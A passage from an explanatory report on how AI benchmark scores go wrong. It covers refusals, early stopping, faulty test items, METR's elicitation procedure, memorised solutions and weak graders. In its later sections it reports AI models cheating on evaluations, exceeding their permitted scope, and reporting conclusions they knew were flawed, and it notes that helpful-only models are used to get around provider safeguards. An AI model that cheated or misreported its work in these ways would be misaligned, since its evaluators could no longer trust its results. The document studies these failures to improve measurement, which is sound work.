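Leaving refusals out can also mislead, because a model may refuse the harder items more often. A model that refuses every item has no score, which happened to Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a task about getting DNA orders past the safety checks of companies that make DNA. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78% on that task and human experts averaged 22%, but these results don't show how the other three models would have done.

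Refusal rates can also change after a model's release. In *BioTIER* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for refusing dangerous biology prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5% after a change to its safeguards. After such a change, a model could score lower on a repeated biology test even if its knowledge of biology was the same.

### Testing models without refusals

To measure ability in these fields, an evaluator needs a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and a way around the provider's filter. A helpful-only version of GPT-5.5 behind the same filter would still have lost 40% of the routine tasks.

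With a helpful-only model, evaluators also don't have to choose between counting refusals as zeros and leaving them out. Suppose the ordinary version of a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. It scores 30% if evaluators count refusals as zeros and 50% if they leave them out. If the helpful-only version solves the same 30 tasks and 12 of the 40 that the ordinary version refused, the model can do 42% of the tasks, so the first score was too low and the second too high.

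In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version without such restrictions. METR's published results do not compare the two, so they don't show how much the restrictions lowered the model's scores. Even a careful comparison might not isolate the effect of refusals, because the training that removes them might also change a model's other skills. It also wouldn't show whether someone trying to misuse the model could get past its safeguards.

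### Stopping with budget left

Even when a model doesn't refuse a task, it can stop working on it too soon. *PaperBench* (2025) gave models up to 12 hours to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, saying either that they had finished or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve.

The researchers then built a scaffold that removed the option to stop and told the models to work in small steps. OpenAI's o1 rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and o3-mini from 2.6% to 8.5%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Claude had not often stopped early, so it had less to gain. The researchers suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, and that Claude might have outscored o1 with a scaffold that only prevented early stopping.

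*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs by seven newer models on AutoLab, a set of research engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent chose to stop, typically after using about a third of its budget. GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its runs this way and used a median of 21% of its time budget. Most of the agents that chose to stop said they had completed the task, and few mentioned the time.

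An agent might stop because it has nothing left to gain. To check this, Zheng and colleagues looked for runs by the same model on the same task that had a similar score when the agent stopped, but that kept going. These runs gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline, and 7.2 points on a second benchmark.

They also used the recorded runs to calculate what would happen if the scaffold started a new attempt whenever an agent quit, and kept the best result. The average AutoLab score would rise by 4.4 points, and GPT-5.5's by 13.4. The gain depends on knowing which result is best. If the scaffold returned the last attempt instead, the average would fall by 7.7 points.

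The time limit in the prompt can change how much work a model does even if the model never reaches it. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours to design an electric aircraft. It scored 14.3 points higher with the longer limit, although none of the four-hour runs reached the limit and 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. Opus seems to have planned less work when it believed it had less time.

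Stating a larger budget doesn't help every model. GLM-5.3 worked for the same amount of time and scored the same on the aircraft task whether it was told it had eight hours or sixteen. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), small models that were told they had 16 actions instead of 8 made about twice as many calls to a source of information that kept failing, but succeeded no more often.

### Answering "I don't know"

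Most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that declines to guess scores lower than an equally able one that guesses. Suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and have no idea about the other 40. The one that guesses will get about 10 of those 40 right and score about 70%, while the one that declines will score 60%.

In this case 60% is the more accurate measure of what both models know. But models often have partial knowledge. If they can rule out two options on each of the 40 questions, guessing raises the score to about 80%, while the model that declines to answer them still gets 60%. Its score leaves out knowledge that a user could get by asking for its best guess. That guess is especially useful when the user can check it, for example by running code.

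Some tests discourage guessing by subtracting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with probability c of being right is worth

c − λ(1 − c)

on average. Guessing pays only if c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1/3 makes the threshold 25%, so a blind guess among four options gains nothing on average. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%. The prompt has to state the rule, because a model that doesn't know the penalty can't tell whether to guess.

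An evaluator can ask for a best answer to every question and a separate estimate of confidence. The prompt should still let the model report faulty questions, such as the Omni-MATH problems with missing pictures. Leaving unanswered questions out of the score isn't a good solution, since the model that declined 40 questions would then score 100%.

### When giving up is a real failure

METR treats a failure of disposition as spurious if an attentive person without special knowledge could notice and correct it, if it recurs mostly in the same direction, and if one general fix would remove it. Ethical refusals usually meet all three conditions. Anyone can recognise them in a transcript, they always stop the model from trying, and METR expects a little further training to remove them. False claims of inability and waiting for a human usually qualify too.

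Early stopping is harder to classify, because persistence and judgement are partly abilities. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent arranges care for a patient, for example by getting an insurer to pay for a walker. Of the 1,053 runs that left required work undone, 71% ended because the agent declared the case finished. The prompt showed how many actions remained, so the agents already had the budget information that METR recommends.

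When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a list of steps that would solve each case, Gemini 3.7 Flash's pass rate rose from 29.8% to 91.5% and Muse Spark 1.2's from 44.0% to 97.2%. The models could carry out the steps but often couldn't work them out themselves. An agent that doesn't know what remains may stop because it believes it has finished. Providing the steps isn't a general fix, because every case needs its own list. By METR's criteria, most of these failures look like real failures of capability.

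In *WorldLeague* (2026), a test of physical tasks, two models typically used only 19% and 15% of their budgets before wrongly declaring that they had finished. But more persistence doesn't always help. Across all the models, none of the 201 attempts that used the whole budget succeeded, perhaps because those tasks were harder.

A reminder to keep going helps only a model that usually stops too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) measures two opposite errors in coding agents: giving up on a problem they could still solve, and continuing after they have enough evidence that something outside their control is blocking them. An agent that makes both errors needs better judgement about when to stop. Similarly, METR counts abandoning a whole task with plenty of budget left as a spurious failure, but treats dropping one approach too easily, or sticking with a bad one for too long, as a tradeoff.

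Some agents notice a mistake and submit the work anyway. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge examined 800 attempts at scientific research. In 82.5% of them, the judge found that the agent had identified a serious flaw in its own work but reported its conclusion unchanged. Fixing one of these flaws would have taken a single line of code. The judge's labels mostly agreed with those of human experts, though Fei and colleagues consider this group of labels less certain than the others.

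A non-expert could often spot this failure, because the agent has written the flaw down. Fei and colleagues suggest that a scaffold could reject the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they haven't tested this. They see no similar remedy for an agent that never considers a second hypothesis, because nothing in its transcript would show what is missing.

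## Finding false failures and measuring their effect

A pass rate does not show whether a model failed because it lacked an ability or because the test was faulty. To find out, an evaluator has to examine the test items, the transcripts (the full records of what the model wrote and did) or the pattern of results across many models. METR's elicitation guidelines, on the ARC Evals website, describe a procedure based on transcripts.

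### METR's procedure

METR divides the tasks into a development set, on which evaluators can experiment freely, and a test set, on which the agent is scored. Evaluators who keep adjusting an agent until it passes particular tasks can't use those tasks to measure how well it does on others.

1. The evaluators prepare the model. They give it basic training in following instructions and using tools, the best scaffold available, and a way to manage tasks too long for its memory. If several versions exist, they use the one that scores highest.
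2. They run the agent on the development set, read the failures and classify each one as spurious, real or a tradeoff.
3. They fix every spurious failure and try to fix the others with training or a better scaffold. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing.
4. They run the agent on the test set and read every failure.
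5. They correct the spurious failures on the test set. They can remove the cause and rerun the task, repair the run at the point where it went wrong and let it continue, or count it as a success. Real failures stay in the score.
6. They write a report that explains why each unsuccessful run failed. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically.

The choice in step 5 can change the score considerably. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 50 test tasks, and the evaluators find that four of the 20 failures were crashes and three were refusals. If they rerun these seven tasks and the agent solves four, its score rises from 60% to 68%. If they count all seven as successes, it rises to 74%.

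METR also lists warning signs. An agent should nearly always succeed on the easiest tasks and almost never on the hardest. Low scores on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and occasional successes on very hard tasks suggest lucky guesses. Wide variation between runs is another sign. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous, or the software may sometimes crash. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators have overfitted the agent to the development tasks.

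Evaluators can check the whole procedure by applying it to a password-locked model, which its developers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a specific password. If the elicitation works, the model should score as well without the password as with it.

The procedure depends on classifying failures correctly. METR's *Resources* page warns that the score will be too high if evaluators excuse real failures as spurious. It will be too low if they count spurious failures as real, or if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a recognisable failure.

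### METR's early classifications

In 2024 METR classified 152 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o, using trained annotators to identify the most important mistake in each. METR judged 78 of the mistakes (51%) spurious, 68 (45%) real and six (4%) tradeoffs. The most common type was bad reasoning, at 28%, and in another 12% the agent submitted its answer too early.

METR then tested whether correcting a mistake would make a failed run succeed, using ten runs in which the agent had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. It rewound each run to that point, had the model propose several next actions, and continued with the first one that didn't contain the error. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. In three of the other six, the agent got stuck repeating an action until it ran out of tokens.

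Removing one spurious mistake therefore doesn't guarantee success. If 40% of spurious failures became successes after repair, an agent that had solved 40% of its tasks would gain about 12 percentage points, compared with about 31 if every spurious failure counted as a success. The 40% success rate after repair is very rough, because METR repaired only ten runs and chose them from tasks where it expected many spurious failures.

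METR's estimate for an early version of OpenAI's o1 was higher. Around 70% of the failures METR observed seemed spurious, including many incorrect uses of tools, even after it had adapted its scaffold to the model. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes this estimate from the system card that OpenAI published with the model in December 2024. METR had no information about the tool formats that OpenAI had used in training. It defined "spurious" broadly, and in its experience with earlier models, a small amount of work fixed only about half of such failures. Both estimates are from 2024, and the shares may be quite different for current agents.

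### Known solutions and human attempts

Evaluators can find some faults before testing any model by running a known solution through the grader. If it fails, the solution, the environment or the grader is faulty. Repeating this check later can reveal that a download link has stopped working or an outside program has changed.

But a known solution usually passes tests that are too strict, because the test author had that solution in mind. The developer's fix for the pylint task, for example, passes that task's overly strict tests. To find this fault, someone who hasn't seen the original solution has to write another one.

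Human attempts can also reveal missing information and ambiguous instructions. METR's contractors worked in the same computer environments as the agents, so a broken environment would have stopped them too. But a person's success doesn't prove that a task is fair to an agent. According to METR's guidelines, people may rely on background knowledge the agent doesn't have, and a website may block automated visitors but not people.

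A person's failure is also hard to interpret, because the person may lack the necessary expertise. In the GPT-4o evaluation, METR had at most two human attempts per task, and the contractors were not always specialists in the subject. Having people attempt long tasks is especially expensive. As of *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

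### Questions that every model fails

A question that no model solves may be broken or just very hard. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level mathematics questions that 49 mathematicians wrote in spring 2026. Ten models tried each question once and left 41 unsolved. Three of those models then tried every question 20 times, which reduced the number to 16. Two stronger systems, with three attempts each, reduced it to two, and newer models reduced it to one in September.

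So nearly all of the 41 questions that first looked impossible could be solved, and experts who reviewed them all after the first round would have spent much of their time on sound questions. Even 20 failures in a row are weak evidence that a question is faulty, because a model with a 5% chance of solving it on each attempt will fail all 20 times 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 19 of the Leipzig questions in only one to three of its 20 attempts at each.

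The contributors read one another's questions, and a language model reviewed them all. The model flagged 16 possible mathematical problems, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions and the removal of three questions. Later, the authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved. During the later rounds of testing, they corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. In the fourth case, the disagreement revealed an error in the original answer, but the model's answer was also wrong.

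This method misses any broken item that at least one model passes. Most of the flawed problems that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified had been passed by at least one model, so the method would have missed them.

### Searching for suspicious patterns

With results from many models, evaluators can look for items that strong models fail and weak models pass. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing. It assumes that one underlying ability determines the results, and that a model with ability θ passes an item of difficulty z with probability

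1 / [1 + e^−(θ − z)]

A model's probability of passing any given item rises with its ability, so models that pass one item should be at least as likely as other models to pass any other. An item is suspicious if the models that pass it tend to do worse on the rest of the test than the models that fail it. Suppose six models score 90%, 80%, 70%, 40%, 30% and 20% on the other items. If the three weakest models pass an item and the three strongest fail it, an expert should check that item.

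One such item, from the school mathematics test GSM8K, asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so models lost the point for writing the price in dollars and cents, as the question did. In a safety test, one prompt used "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that took it to mean an animal scored better than models that understood the slang.

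Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks, and experts examined the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of these items had real flaws. In GSM8K, the method found 16 faulty questions that an earlier manual revision had missed. That revision had moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place in the rankings.

The search needs results from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, which would be very expensive for a benchmark of long agent tasks. The results also depend on the choice of statistic, and none of those they tested found every faulty question. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) warns that some widely used statistics measure how strongly a question is related to the rest of the test but not whether the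 relationship is positive or negative, so they can miss a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass.

The search also can't detect a fault that makes every model fail, because an item with the same result for every model doesn't correlate with anything. *DualEval* (2026), which estimates item difficulty and model ability together, includes a programming problem that none of 18 models passed and places it at the hardest end of its scale. It would place a problem that was impossible to pass there too.

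A sound item can also produce a suspicious pattern. If it requires a skill that the rest of the test doesn't, models that are strong overall may do badly on it. A weak model may have seen the answer in training. *DualEval* gives this as a possible reason why its lowest-ranked model passed a medical question that leading models failed.

### Audits by AI agents and checklists

AI agents can now check thousands of test items for faults. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, each task's instructions, environment and tests, and asked it to report any problems with evidence. It reported major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety tests, which often need more complicated grading.

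Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings and at least partly agreed with 91%. If the 73% held for every flagged task, about 19% of all tasks would have a confirmed major fault. But the agent also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had separately proposed fixes for 21 distinct problems, and an audit with an older model found 14 of these exactly and three in part.

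That audit also used transcripts, which can reveal faults that appear only when a task runs, such as a change in outside software. Across eight benchmarks, adding transcripts raised the share of tasks found to have a major fault by an average of 8.5 percentage points. Reviewers fully agreed with 92% of 25 such findings sampled from SWE-bench Verified. But audits with and without transcripts often disagreed. On average, the audit without transcripts reported only 53% of the major faults found by the one with them.

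Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. These gains may overstate the effect of the faults, because if the flagged tasks are harder than the others, removing them would raise scores even if they had no faults.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that BenchGuard, a similar AI auditing system, checked 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15 and found 83.3% of the faults that experts had identified. Wang and colleagues give 54% as BenchGuard's best result with a single model, so the higher figure presumably combines results from several models. Experts still have to confirm the findings, and an agent that can't solve a problem may not notice that the reference answer is wrong.

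Checklists help benchmark makers review the design of a test. According to Wang and colleagues, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, covers task validity (whether a task tests the intended ability), outcome validity (whether the grader's verdict matches what the agent achieved), and how the makers report the benchmark and its results. A checklist can reveal that a benchmark has no check on its grader, but somebody still has to work through each question to find wrong reference answers. Experts also have to apply the checklist by hand.

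### The effect on a time horizon

The effect of faulty tasks on a whole evaluation can be larger than their number suggests. METR's time horizon is a good example. METR now calculates it differently from the sum over seven difficulty levels in its 2024 protocol. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people at work. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero, is then fitted to the model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

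P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^k]

where P(t) is the chance of solving a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes at 50% success and about 30 minutes at 80%, which implies that k is about 0.8. On this curve, the model solves about 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. Because the curve falls gradually, small errors in the success rate have a large effect on the time horizon. If the model's success rate on tasks of around three hours were 5 percentage points higher, the time horizon would be more than a quarter longer.

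Excluding the seven faulty tasks mentioned earlier, from a total of 170, raised the model's time horizon by about 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes, and raised GPT-5's by the same proportion. The faults had therefore made both models look weaker without changing how they compared. METR concluded that its risk assessment did not need to change.

The new estimate is well within the original margin of error, which reached 5 hours 50 minutes. But this margin mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite. Faulty tasks that no agent can pass always push the estimate down, and adding more tasks with the same share of faults would narrow the margin without correcting this underestimate.

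To check how long a time horizon the suite could measure, METR also calculated one for an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had done. Its time horizon was about 10 hours with all the tasks and 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven. That is an increase of about 56%, twice as much as for the two real models. Both figures are too high for any real agent, because they combine the luckiest results.

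### Why the problem grows as models improve

Broken items account for more of a model's failures as the model gets better. If a share b of items is broken and the model solves a share p of the sound ones, the share of its failures that come from broken items is

b / [b + (1 − b)(1 − p)]

This assumes that no output passes a broken item and that the grader makes no mistakes on the others. The table shows the result for a benchmark of 1,000 items, 100 of them broken.

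| Sound items solved | Reported score | Total failures | Share of failures from broken items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 730 | 14% |
| 60% | 54% | 460 | 22% |
| 90% | 81% | 190 | 53% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 109 | 92% |

The 100 broken items cause 100 failures in every row, while failures on sound items fall from 630 to 9, so broken items account for a growing share of all failures. They also lower the scores of stronger models more, by 3 points for the weakest model and almost 10 for the strongest. In practice the share grows more slowly, because strong models pass some items that reviewers consider broken.

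Faults in a benchmark also become easier to find as models improve, as happened on CORE-Bench. To find the 100 broken items, a reviewer would have to read 730 failures from the weakest model in the table, but only 109 from the strongest. An evaluator who trusted an audit made when models were weak could therefore badly underestimate the number of faults.

### The costs of correction

Careful review takes a lot of expert time. Truong and colleagues needed two licensed medical professionals to check the medical questions and a native speaker to check a Thai exam. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete its elicitation procedure within a month, but a developer may want to release a model sooner.

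Repairs also make new scores hard to compare with old ones. In January 2026 METR removed 15 tasks from its suite, updated 53 and added 73. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, and others were easy to cheat on. The estimates for several models changed considerably.

| Model | Old time horizon | New time horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
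| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Time horizons since 2023 also grew faster on the new suite, doubling every 131 days instead of about every 165. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so these changes don't measure the effect of the repairs alone. Comparing GPT-4's old result with GPT-5's new one gives a 25-fold increase, while using the new suite for both models gives a 59-fold increase. Rerunning older models solves this problem only where they are still available. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had tested before.

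A repair can also fit one test too closely. If an agent's browser doesn't show part of a web page that a task requires, an evaluator could add a special rule for that page. The score would rise, but the browser would still fail on other sites. METR's guidelines therefore treat this kind of failure as a tradeoff, although it looks like a simple bug. To find out whether a repair helps more generally, the evaluator has to test the agent on tasks that weren't used to design the repair.

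## Errors that raise scores, and which way the balance falls

Removing false failures raises a score, but a model can also pass a task without having the ability that the task should test. It may remember the solution, exploit a fault in the test, submit incomplete work that a weak test accepts, or guess correctly. Even a legitimate pass may not predict performance on real work if the task is much tidier than the job it represents. Whether evaluations underestimate models overall depends on how large these errors are compared with the false failures.

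### Remembered solutions

SWE-bench Verified is especially prone to contamination (the presence of test questions or solutions in a model's training data) because its bugs and their fixes come from popular public projects. The February 2026 audit that found faulty tests in this benchmark also looked for memorized solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible.

To test whether other models had also memorized solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 could see the original fix and the hidden tests, and it had 15 turns to try different ways of eliciting memorized material. A judge model rated the answers, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.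 Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change, named the file and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini produced details of a task's description and fix from its identification number alone.

The audit shows that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how many points this added to their scores. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, and some of those points may reflect GPT-5.2's real ability. If a model can fix a bug and also remembers the function name that an overly strict test requires, its memory prevents a false negative.

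Older evidence suggests that contamination can have a large effect. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, a sceptical review of benchmarks, cites a test on which GPT-4 answered 65% of public physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. Fodor also doubted that FrontierMath, whose problems are private, tests mathematical competence, because it checks only final answers and a model might guess them using shortcuts. That doubt is weaker now that OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the revised Tier 4 and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, which had no known answers to remember.

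OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But a model with the right tools can look up a solution during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

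### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a similar case in a 2025 article on cheating in evaluations. Scale AI found that models were looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. NIST argues that a solution the evaluator did not intend undermines the measurement whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule. Such solutions also put models that follow the instructions at a disadvantage.

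AISI found that every model it examined had attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures include unsuccessful attempts, and the automated monitor may have missed some. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* adds that staff read the transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and that, as far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

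A model can also take a shortcut without breaking any rule. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks. In one AutoLab task, the agent had to produce an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best design was publicly documented, and the agent got full marks for reproducing it, with no sign that it had searched for a design itself. Recalling a known design is sensible in ordinary work, but it doesn't show that the agent can discover one.

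Shao and colleagues measured the effect of a shortcut as

G = S(exploit) − S(intended)

where S(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and S(intended) is the score on the same task without it. In the cases where they could compare the two, the gap was between 0.45 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparisons cover only tasks where an agent had used a shortcut, so they don't show how much a whole benchmark's score was inflated. But shortcuts were common on some benchmarks. The audit found evidence of them in 67% of runs on one science benchmark and on two-thirds of AutoLab's tasks, the same set on which agents often stop too early.

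METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much cheating can affect a result. METR counted a run as cheating if the model improved its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task ruled out. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested using its ReAct scaffold. The model's time horizon depended on how METR treated those runs.

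| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting the cheating runs as failures makes the estimate too low if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes probably makes the estimate too high, because it credits the model with skills that it did not use. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for this estimate. It also makes the model look too capable if the model cheats mainly on tasks that it can't solve.

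The estimates differ so much partly because METR's suite contains few very long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The formula for the time horizon also turns moderate differences in success rate into huge differences in hours. If GPT-5.6 Sol's curve were as steep as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, the three estimates would imply success rates of about 43%, 77% and 91% on a 16-hour task.

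METR did not accept any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. OpenAI built a test to see whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and its rate of cheating, but NIST cites a study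 of deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. Those results may not apply to ordinary tests, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task.

### Weak tests and lucky guesses

A model can also get credit for wrong work without looking for a shortcut. *SWE-ABS* distinguishes two weaknesses in programming tests. Some tests never run the code the model changed, while others run it but don't check its behaviour closely enough.

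*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task from the charting library seaborn, which was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values. The test was so limited that an incorrect patch passed. The paper also cites a finding that agents could pass 5.3% of SWE-bench Verified's tasks without fixing the reported problem. An older study, summarised in *What's in a Benchmark?*, found that 12.75% of 251 patches by an agent using GPT-4 were wrong but had passed.

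Short programming exercises have had the same problem. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, fell by up to 28.9% when there were 80 times as many tests. On a similar set called MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that longer tests rejected. Only about half of those programs were wrong, so the longer tests had also rejected some correct code.

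A single benchmark can contain large errors in both directions. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites a finding that the grader in τ-bench, the family that includes the simulated airline tasks from the first section, counted some empty responses as successes. But faults in the airline tasks lowered scores.

Guessing matters most on multiple-choice tests. If a person or model guesses blindly whenever they don't know the answer, the share of answers they know is

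K = (S − g)/(1 − g)

where S is the score and g is the chance of a lucky guess. Fodor notes that on GPQA, a four-option science test, experts scored 65% and non-experts with internet access scored 34%. The formula puts their actual knowledge at about 53% and 12%, so guessing added 12 points to the experts' score and 22 to the non-experts'. It would add only 2.5 points for a model that knows 90% of the answers. On questions that ask for an exact number or formula, a lucky guess is much less likely.

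### Passing a test and producing usable work

A program can pass fair, thorough tests and still not be ready for use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

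Four of the 15 attempts passed the tests, and only one of those had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each passing attempt, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a typical task. The agent could often solve the programming problem but did not complete the rest of the job.

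METR did not treat this as a limit on the model's ability. It had put only modest effort into elicitation, and both projects have unusually high standards. The model might have done some of the missing work if the prompt had asked for it more clearly, so some of the failures could be false ones caused by poor elicitation.

METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in 2026, with SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automatic tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted in the past. They did not know whether an AI or a person had written each patch. They would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, merge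 rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, compared with 35 points without it.

The maintainers also checked 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. This seems to conflict with Aggarwal and Hu's finding that loosening overly strict tests could credit a typical leading submission with another 45 problems, roughly a third of its failures. But METR's sample was small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The two studies also used different standards. If the question is whether the model can fix the bug, rejecting a clumsy patch that works is a false negative, but a maintainer might still refuse to merge that patch.

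Test tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and reports that agents did worse on messier ones. The people timed for the human baseline were skilled but new to the material, so they probably took longer than someone who already knew the project. A two-hour time horizon therefore does not mean that a model can do two hours of an experienced employee's work.

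In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show the risk of treating scores on programming tasks as a measure of general research ability, though the scores themselves may still be accurate.

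### Why reviewing only the failures gives a biased result

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and can do 60 of them. The grader wrongly fails 10 of those 60 and wrongly passes 10 of the other 40, so the model scores 50 + 10 = 60, which matches its true ability. If reviewers check only the 40 recorded failures, they find 10 grading errors and raise the score from 60 to 70. If they check only the 60 recorded passes, they find the other 10 errors and lower the score from 60 to 50. If they check both groups, the corrections cancel and the score stays at 60.

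Many of the audits that found false negatives covered mainly failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and acknowledges that it could not estimate false positives. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified and METR's search for faulty tasks in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max results also covered mainly failures.

*ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) corrected a benchmark of data-processing tasks, starting from the tasks that one agent had failed. The corrections apply to every agent, but choosing tasks this way can still bias them. If a reference answer was wrong and the first agent made the same mistake, it passed and nobody reviewed the task. The researchers tested a second agent on the corrected benchmark but did not examine its failures in the same way, because a full run took days and cost hundreds of dollars.

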